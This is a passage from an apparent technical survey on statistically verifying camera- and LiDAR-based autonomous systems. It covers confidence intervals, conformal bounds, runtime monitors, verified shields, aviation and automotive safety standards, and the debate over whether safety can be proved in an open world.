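A frequency from a finite sample can differ from the true probability. The Clopper–Pearson method computes an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, for any sample size. In the lane-keeping example, 50 errors in 1,000 images give a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 6.5 per cent, and 200 errors give 17.6 to 22.6 per cent. Both intervals are correct with at least 90 per cent confidence, because each has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The probability of leaving the road within 100 images is then between 47 and 75 per cent. This range is wide even with 1,000 images per state, because small differences in the error rates add up over 100 images.

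Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that error comes from variation in a network's behaviour within a cell as well as from sampling. Suppose the braking car's network detects an obstacle in 95 per cent of images at 10 metres and 75 per cent at 20 metres. A model with one cell for this range might use the average, 85 per cent, which is too optimistic for a car at 20 metres, however many images are collected from the cell.

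Cleaveland and colleagues use logistic regression to estimate how detection varies within each cell, and they widen the interval to account for that variation. They prove that, with high probability, the calculated chance of safety is no higher than the true one. They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on an emergency-braking system that uses the YOLO11 object detector. The method's safety estimates were conservative in this test, unlike those of simpler methods.

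Intervals can also guide a running system. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a program that tracks the possible true states and their probabilities, given the network's outputs so far. Because the error rates are intervals, many probability distributions fit the same outputs. The program permits an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under all of them. Computing a set that contains all these distributions was too slow for the largest of the paper's four benchmarks. Sampling them is faster but gives no guarantee.

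### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error without a Markov chain. It assumes that the test errors and the next error are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from any fixed distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose engineers have measured 99 distance errors and want a bound for the next one. Among all 100 errors, the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of 95 per cent, and in that case it's no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 measured errors. In general, for N measured errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the measured error with rank

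⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when they are sorted from smallest to largest. If this rank exceeds N, there is no finite bound. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore needs at least 19 measurements, and a 99.999 per cent guarantee needs 99,999.

Successive images from one drive aren't exchangeable, because the vehicle moves and its later states depend on its earlier errors. Whole drives can be exchangeable if they start from independently chosen states under the same conditions. Engineers can therefore record the largest error in each drive and apply the method to these maxima. The bound then covers every image of a new drive, but large errors near one corner make it loose for the rest of the drive. Time-based methods reduce this problem by giving each time step its own bound.

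### Bounds that depend on the state

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, argue that perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been driving. Their method, published in December, has four steps:

1. Divide the states into regions. A search program chooses the boundaries so that the error bounds are small where the vehicle spends most of its time, especially early in the drive.
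2. For each region, take the largest error that each recorded drive had there, and compute a conformal bound from these values.
3. Choose the regions' failure probabilities so that they add up to at most the permitted total, here 5 per cent. All the bounds then hold together for at least 95 per cent of drives.
4. Compute the reachable set with Verisig, treating the bounds as worst-case limits.

At least 95 per cent of drives stay within the error bounds, and on all of those drives the vehicle stays within the reachable set, as with a perception contract.

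One of their two tests used a model racing car that drives around a corner for five seconds. A convolutional network reads 21 LiDAR rays, and a filter combines its estimates over time. They recorded 4,000 drives and used half to set the bounds and half to test them. The table compares one of their best results with the two best time-based ones.

| Bounds | Total reachable area | Closest approach to a wall | Test drives within bounds | Computing time |
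|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 212.5 h |
| Time-based, 200 drives for tuning | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% | 195.5 h |
| Time-based, 300 drives for tuning | 2.479 m² | 19.99 cm | 94.7% | 198.0 h |

The state-based bounds covered more test drives, but they shrank the reachable area by only half a per cent and increased the proved distance from the wall by only about a centimetre. Tracking the car's possible paths took most of the computing time. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, so each uncertain estimate can split the reachable set in two. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to keep the total below 300. When they allowed at most 100 branches, the proof took 109 hours and gave the same distance from the wall.

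The advantage was larger on the Mountain Car hill-climbing problem described earlier, this time with blurred camera images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21 per cent smaller in total than with the best time-based bounds, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with time-based bounds.

### Checking the model against new data

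All these guarantees concern the conditions in which engineers collected the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a way to check whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. The researchers first build a model with Clopper–Pearson intervals and compute the lowest probability of safety that these intervals allow. They then collect labelled images in the new environment and calculate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the original intervals.

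This second step uses Bayesian statistics. For each state, the program starts with a uniform prior distribution over the error rates and updates it with the new counts. It then draws many possible sets of error rates from the updated distribution and calculates the share that lies inside the intervals. If the share is 70 per cent and the old model guarantees safety with a probability of 90 per cent, then, with 70 per cent confidence, the system is safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

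In a simulated test, a vehicle had to reach a point whose position it could only estimate. The confidence was between 65 and 78 per cent in four data sets from unchanged conditions, and zero in ten with a strong bias in the estimates. The researchers left out smaller biases because they could not be certain whether the old model covered them, so the test shows only that the method detects large changes.

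Reporting a single confidence for the whole system also requires combining the confidences of the individual states. The theorem supports using the lowest confidence of any state. The experiments use the median because states with few images would otherwise dominate. Almost half of the states can then have a lower confidence than the reported one, and these could be the states near the edge of the road.

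The guaranteed probability of success also depends on the size of the cells. In the same test, halving the cell width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised it from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent, although the vehicle had not changed. A low guaranteed probability may therefore be due more to large cells than to a dangerous system.

### Errors that come in runs

The Markov chains assume that the network's errors in successive images are independent given the state. Suppose the braking car's network misses the obstacle in 10 per cent of images, and the car crashes only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the network misses one obstacle in ten in every image and always detects the others, the probability is one in ten, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

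Separate models for bright and dark scenes remove one common cause of such runs, but others remain, such as glare, a dirty lens or an unusual vehicle. TaxiNet's image check has the same weakness. If each image failed independently with a probability of 17.9 per cent, ten failures in a row would have a probability of about three in 100 million, but dirt on the lens could make every image fail.

Using an interval for the error rate doesn't solve the problem of runs of errors. Scarbro and Mangal let the error rate change at every step, as long as it stays within its interval. But an interval of 8 to 12 per cent excludes a network that, after one miss, misses the same obstacle again 90 per cent of the time. Conformal bounds for whole drives do allow for runs of errors, because each drive counts as a single observation.

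### Few samples and rare errors

The methods make different allowances for finite data:

| Work | Result |
|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Point estimates, with confidence intervals for up to three steering decisions |
| Watson and colleagues | Point estimates only |
| Cleaveland and colleagues | Intervals, widened for variation within cells |
| Scarbro and Mangal | Intervals |
| *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* | Intervals, and a confidence that they apply to new data |
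| Geng and colleagues | Error bounds that hold for at least 95 per cent of drives |

The difference matters most for errors that never occurred in the sample. TaxiNet did not report a right heading for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, so the point-estimate model gives this error a probability of zero. At 95 per cent confidence, the data rule out only rates above about 0.14 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if n images produce no errors, the error rate is below 3/n at the same confidence level. To show that an error occurs in less than one in a million images from a given state, engineers would need about three million images from that state, all without the error.

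The 95 per cent in the racing-car result is also modest for a safety guarantee. It covers a single five-second drive, and the proof doesn't apply to the remaining 5 per cent of drives. Those drives won't necessarily crash. But over 100 independent drives, the guaranteed probability that all stay within the bounds is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The 95 per cent is also an average, so drives from a particular starting position could fail much more often.

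### When conditions change

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change of controller from a change in what the camera sees. A new controller may take the vehicle to some states more often than the old one did, but it doesn't change how the network responds to images from a given state, so the confusion matrix remains valid if the cells are small enough. Conformal bounds generally need new data, because drives with the new controller are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

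Rain or new road markings change the network's responses within each state, which makes both the matrix and the conformal bound unreliable. An engineer with only bright images of the taxiway would have calculated an error probability of 3 per cent over 40 steps, but the probability in the dark is 55 per cent. More bright images would have narrowed the confidence interval without moving it closer to 55 per cent.

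## What a verification result contributes to a safety argument

A company that wants to put the braking car on public roads has to persuade a regulator that the car is safe enough. It does this with a safety argument, which is a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Any single proof or test supports only one claim in that case, and its value depends on how well the company can support the other claims.

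### Six claims about the braking car

The argument for the braking car could consist of these claims:

| Link | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The danger is hitting a stopped obstacle, and d > 0 rules it out | Judgement, accident records |
| Operating conditions | The car drives at up to 10 m/s in daylight on dry roads, where it can always brake at 5 m/s² | Judgement, brake tests, field data |
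| System property | If every estimate is within 2 metres of the truth and D = 13, the car never reaches the obstacle | Proof |
| Perception requirement | In the operating conditions, every estimate is within 2 metres of the truth | Testing, field data |
| Network property | Around each test image, brightness changes within a given range move the estimate by at most 0.5 metres | Proof |
| Deployed code | The car's computer evaluates the same function that the verifier analysed | Some proof, mostly testing |

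Proof works best for the system property, which follows from the equations of motion for drives of any length. The hazard and the operating conditions are choices about what to prevent and where to drive, so people have to defend them with judgement and data. For the deployed code, engineers can prove parts of the translation correct, but they still have to test the exported file and the chip's arithmetic.

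The perception requirement is the weakest step in the argument, and the network property supports it only indirectly. Suppose a test image taken at 10.5 metres gives an estimate of 12 metres, an error of 1.5 metres. If the proof shows that brightness changes within the verified range move the estimate by at most 0.5 metres, the error stays within 2 metres for every such version of the image. The proof doesn't cover streets where nobody has recorded any images.

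A rough calculation shows where more work would reduce risk most. The probability that at least one claim fails during a drive is at most the sum of the claims' individual failure probabilities. If the perception requirement has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and each of the other five claims has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the sum is 1.05 per cent. A perfect proof of the deployed code would lower it only to 1.04 per cent.

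### What regulators and standards ask for

European aviation rules for learned components are still proposals. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first part of a two-stage proposal.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the evidence an applicant has to provide to show that a system does its job safely within a declared set of conditions. The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, checks on the training data, monitoring in operation and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. These correspond closely to the links in the table, but the paper doesn't mention formal methods.

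EASA has also studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace as part of learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that engineers have trained and checked a model properly. According to EASA's page on a later research project, MLEAP, the study identified formal methods as an efficient means of meeting certification objectives. An applicant may therefore be able to use a proof as evidence, but this finding does not make one mandatory.

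EASA's main guidance is its Concept Paper. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, open for comment until 12 August, which adds systems that operate with no human present. Issue 02 contains a table of the objectives an applicant must meet again after a change. According to EASA, nearly all the objectives for data, training and implementation apply again if a system approved for one airport is moved to another. If the same trained model is moved to a new chip, most of the evidence about data and training carries over, but all 11 implementation objectives apply again.

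The claims about the braking car divide similarly. A new city affects the perception requirement, and a new chip affects the deployed code. The proof of the system property still holds after both changes, provided the brakes work as well on the new city's roads.

The main international standard for learned components in aircraft is also unfinished. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave a publication target of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents expected in mid-2027. It is therefore still undecided how much credit formal methods will receive under the final standard.

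ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a specification for the safety of AI components in road vehicles. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Robustness is a property of the network, so following ISO/IEC 24029-2 would not show that the perception requirement is met.

### An argument for a runway camera

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study, but the report is not FAA policy. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed an input filter and a network. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a flight management system combines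 the three results. A failure could be catastrophic, so Paul and colleagues assume the highest assurance level, DAL A.

Their argument has to establish three properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do.
- Correctness: the implementation meets the requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
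- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

A robustness proof would support Correctness. Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can trace the parts of a network back to separate requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to list every way the component could fail and to counter each failure with a requirement on the component or on the system that receives its output. They acknowledge that proving the list complete is hard.

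The list comes from a hazard assessment, in which engineers consider both the loss and the malfunction of each function. For the distance estimate, a malfunction is a wrong number, which the error limit in the braking proof covers. The proof doesn't cover a loss, such as when a frozen camera produces no estimate, because the hybrid program assumes that a fresh estimate arrives at least every T seconds. The company needs an extra rule, such as braking whenever an estimate is late.

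The runway requirements are less precise than verification requires. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway but gives no tolerance. Another requires the training data to cover all known variations in the input except deliberate attacks. A third requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

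That alarm would miss an error that all three networks share. The example network, trained on simulated images from all four lighting conditions, had a combined mean squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. If darkness caused the same error in all three networks, their wrong estimates would agree. The example data also come only from a camera on the right wing, so the other two camera positions would need their own data.

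Paul and colleagues provide the structure of an argument and leave whoever builds such a system to supply the evidence. They don't prescribe a method or tool for showing that a premise holds, so an engineer could use a proof, a test or an analysis.

### Obstacle detection on freight trains

The closest published example to the braking car is a driverless freight train. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that authorities could already certify one for speeds up to 120 km/h. In their design, neural networks only detect obstacles, and conventional software handles the remaining safety functions. Existing railway standards are then enough to certify most of the train, and only the detector needs newer ones, such as ANSI/UL 4600 for autonomous products.

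The detector consists of three subsystems with two channels each. The train uses a result only if all three subsystems agree, and otherwise goes into a safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for this design, or less than one hazardous failure in 1,100 years of continuous operation, even with cameras as the only sensors. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection above 120 km/h.

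A mathematical analysis of the network's layers divides the possible images into classes, and statistical tests on these classes then give an upper limit on the remaining error probability, with a stated confidence. The analysis helps engineers choose the tests, but the method doesn't prove that the network recognises obstacles.

The calculated rate depends on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Suppose each of three detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. But if one miss in 100 comes from fog that blinds all three cameras, all three miss an obstacle about once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often. Requiring agreement also causes more unnecessary stops, since a single false alarm stops the train.

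### Checking a landing camera in flight

A runtime monitor can look for signs that the perception requirement has failed. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapt a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in an image. The check works as follows:

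1. For every corner coordinate, the network outputs a position and a standard deviation, its own estimate of the likely error.
2. The software finds the camera pose that fits the corners best, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. It projects the real corners into the image from that pose and measures how far they lie from the network's corners.
4. It divides these differences by the standard deviations, after a correction for the fit, and adds up the squares.

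If the sum is too large, no plausible pose fits the corners, and the software rejects the image. Four corners give eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors are normally distributed with the predicted standard deviations, the sum exceeds a value x with probability e^(−x/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore rejects one correct image in 1,000, or about one every half minute at 30 images per second.

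The printed algorithm rejects an image when the probability density at the sum is high, which would reject consistent images. The surrounding text describes the opposite rule, which raises an alarm when the sum is large, and only that rule makes sense.

On 1,261 validation images, the average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. To test the alarm, Valentin and colleagues simulated a common mistake, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The sums for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases. The network's standard deviations were slightly too small, so they suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent. This divides every sum by 1.44, which reduces false alarms but also makes the check less sensitive.

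The check can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose the braking car's network marks the top, middle and bottom of an obstacle 1.5 metres high. With the pinhole camera from earlier, the obstacle is 70 pixels high at 10.7 metres, so the correct marks are at heights of 70, 35 and 0 pixels. If the network places the top mark at 50, the computed distance is 15 metres and the car doesn't brake. But the middle mark is ten pixels from the midpoint of the other two, which can trigger an alarm. If the network instead places the marks at 60, 35 and 10, the computed distance is again 15 metres, but the middle mark is exactly at the midpoint, so the check finds no error.

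Such a check also requires a known shape. Runways have published dimensions, but an obstacle on the road can be almost anything.

### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe. In a common design, a monitor switches between a complicated controller and a simple fallback that engineers can verify. The proof must show that the fallback succeeds from every state in which the monitor can switch to it. In the cruise-control proof described earlier, for example, the fallback brakes when the gap is too small for the network's guarantee to apply.

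The braking car's fallback is to brake, which works only if the alarm comes early enough. Suppose the car used the runway system's rule and waited for ten suspicious images in a row. At the last good image, more than D − ε metres remain. The first suspicious image comes a metre later, and the tenth comes nine metres after that. Stopping takes ten metres, so D has to be at least 20 + ε instead of 11 + ε. Waiting for ten images causes fewer false alarms but makes the car brake much earlier for every obstacle.

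The fallback must also not rely on the component that has failed. Braking needs no camera, but steering around the obstacle would.

### A small verified module around a large model

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow written instructions. A large model reads the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, chooses the action from these numbers and readings from LiDAR or a position sensor. Corsi and colleagues verify only the small network, but they do so for every list the large model could output, so a mistake by the large model can't invalidate the result.

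The verifier divides the small network's input space into a certified region and a remainder. In the certified region, the robot carries out the chosen action directly. In the remainder, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a safety rule. The table shows the simulation results.

| Task | Input space certified | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
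|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The shield lowered the success rate most with the off-the-shelf model, by almost 12 percentage points, even though it replaced only 1.13 per cent of the actions.

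Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical indoor robot in 18 runs. It never collided when the shield was active, while 27.8 per cent of runs without the shield ended in a collision. The robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs either way. At 95 per cent confidence, 18 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 15 per cent.

The certificate is probabilistic. In the simulated tasks, the verifier's target is 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region's volume is unsafe. A robot doesn't visit all parts of the region equally often, so the violation rate can differ from the unsafe share of the volume. For the indoor robot with the custom model, the bound on the violation rate is 0.4 per cent if the robot's inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, but it rises to 39 per cent if they are spread evenly over only 1 per cent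 of the space.

This design takes the camera out of the safety argument. In a similar braking car, a small module would read the distance from a radar and brake below 13 metres, whatever the camera network reported. The company would have to justify the radar's error limit instead. Other sensors also fail, as the racing car's LiDAR did in a hallway with reflective surfaces. Some requirements can't be met without images, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table.

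### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Researchers disagree about how far this kind of argument can be extended. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proofs of safety for AI systems in general. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, summarises the scheme as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system safe relative to both. The braking car is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limit on perception error, its specification is d > 0, and its verifier is KeYmaera X.

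The proof about the car's motion needs only a lower limit on the deceleration, not an accurate model of tyres and brakes. Engineers can measure this limit and reduce it by a safety margin, and the proof then covers drives of any length. Sceptics are therefore too pessimistic about the car's motion when they argue that physical models are too crude, and data about the starting state too incomplete, for anything stronger than guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

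The objection is much stronger for the camera, because nobody knows a comparable limit that covers everything it might record. The proof also assumes that the car starts more than 11 metres from the obstacle, which the car can check only with the camera. Stronger or more efficient theorem provers would not remove this difficulty, because they cannot justify the premises of the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. The talk distinguishes four levels (properties, specifications, implementations and reality) and warns of a substantial gap between each level and the next. All three gaps exist in the braking car:

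- The property is that the car never hits anything, and the specification is d > 0. If engineers measure d from a camera 1.5 metres behind the front bumper, the car can hit the obstacle while d is still positive.
- The specification assumes that the brake comes on at the moment of the image. If the computer takes 0.05 seconds to process the image, the car travels another half metre first.
- The implementation sends a braking command, but on a wet road the car may slow down at less than 5 m/s².

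Engineers can close the first two gaps by adding 2 metres to the threshold, which makes the condition D ≥ 13 + ε. With D = 13, the car then tolerates no perception error. The formal proof of the original model would still be correct, but engineers could not detect the problem from it.

Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks with even a few billion parameters too large to verify, and calls conclusions that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers completely irrelevant. The first claim is consistent with the competition results described earlier, where even the largest vision network had far fewer parameters. The second claim is too strong, because Murray found no false certificates for normally trained networks at ordinary values of ε.

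The talk recommends spending the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. For the braking car, attempting a proof partly answered this by showing at which distances an error is dangerous, and therefore which images are most important to test.

Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, defends a narrower aim. The plan combines operating software that engineers have already proved free of certain faults with sensors that have known failure rates. A simple, verified program then stops the driving network from breaking Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules meant to ensure that a car doesn't cause accidents, although others may still crash into it.

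One commenter objected that the rules establish this only in a greatly simplified world. Manheim first wrote that cars following the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, then changed "have" to "cause". The distinction matters in traffic, where no car can avoid every reckless driver. It matters very little for the braking car, because a stopped obstacle does nothing that could make it responsible for a collision.

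Manheim treats sensor reliability as a largely solved engineering problem, handled by measuring failure rates and adding redundancy. This is reasonable for a camera's hardware. If one cable in a million breaks each day, a second cable helps, because the two rarely break together. But if a network doesn't recognise a white lorry, a second copy adds no protection, because it has the same fault.

Another commenter doubted that a verified program could restrict the network without either making the car drive badly or permitting unsafe actions. Manheim answered that most of the rules are simple checks of speed and distance. In the highway experiments described earlier, such a monitor prevented the network's crashes behind a braking car. This supports Manheim's answer, but only for a program that has exact data.

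In a reply to the post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that the difficulty lies in perception. A controller can be cautious only if the perception system provides accurate uncertainty estimates. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for inputs like those in the training data, but not for new kinds of input. The system can detect novelty only if the network's internal values differ between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this. He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

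The evidence from cameras mostly supports Dietterich. As the Audi waypoint network showed, a late layer may have lost information that the network doesn't need for its task, and a monitor reading that layer can't recover it. The runway check partly avoids this problem by comparing the corners with known geometry, so it can reject a confident mistake on a new kind of image. But it can do this only if the corners are inconsistent, and the predicted uncertainties still affect the result.

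Dietterich adds that people have to maintain safety after a system goes into service, by investigating near misses and updating the design, and that budget cuts and staff turnover often weaken this work. For the braking car, the operating conditions change as new kinds of vehicle appear on the road that are not in the original test images.

Manheim agreed that nobody can prove safety in general in an open world, but maintained that the narrower task is feasible. Dietterich suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions. Manheim changed the post's title accordingly.

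The braking car proof contributes to this by narrowing its assumption from an error limit at every distance to a condition on the single image taken between 10 and 11 metres from the obstacle. If an independent radar could also trigger the brake, it would be enough that the camera and the radar don't both overestimate the distance in that metre.
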